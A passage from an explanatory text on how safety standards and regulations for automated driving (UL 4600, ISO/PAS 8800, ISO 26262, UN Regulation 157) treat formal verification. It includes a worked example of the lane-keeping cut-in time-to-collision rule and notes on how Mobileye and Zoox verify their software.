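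UL 4600 calls for a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, with evidence for each claim. A formal proof can be part of that evidence, but the developer also has to justify its assumptions. If the proof is that a car keeps its distance, the developer has to show where the error bound ε comes from and what happens when an error exceeds it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test them. None of these three documents requires a formal proof of the whole driving system. ISO 26262, the older standard for faults in car electronics, recommends formal verification for some high-risk software but doesn't require it.

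UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, has more specific requirements. One concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in front. If its speed stays constant and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is the time needed to respond within 0.35 s and then brake at 6 m/s². At a speed difference of 6 m/s, the limit is 0.85 s, or a gap of 5.1 m. The rule applies to the true gap, so a car whose reading may be 1 m too long has to react just as promptly when it measures 6.1 m.

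Like a theorem, the requirement states assumptions about the other vehicle and a guarantee that follows from them. Approval authorities check it by running tests and auditing the manufacturer's documents, without requiring a proof. UN working groups have also drafted broader rules for automated driving, based on a safety case, audits, tests and reports from cars in use.

There is little public evidence that companies formally verify their complete driving systems. Mobileye, whose chief executive Amnon Shashua is one of the inventors of RSS, says it builds those rules into its driving software. That puts a proved rule into a commercial product, but it doesn't prove that the perception software supplies correct inputs or that the program implements the rule correctly. After the Las Vegas crash, Zoox checked its update in simulation, on test vehicles with drivers and through an internal safety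 review. Its report doesn't mention a formal proof, and neither do the reports on the bus and the towed pickup. However, companies don't have to state on recall forms how they verified their software, so some may use formal methods without disclosing it there.
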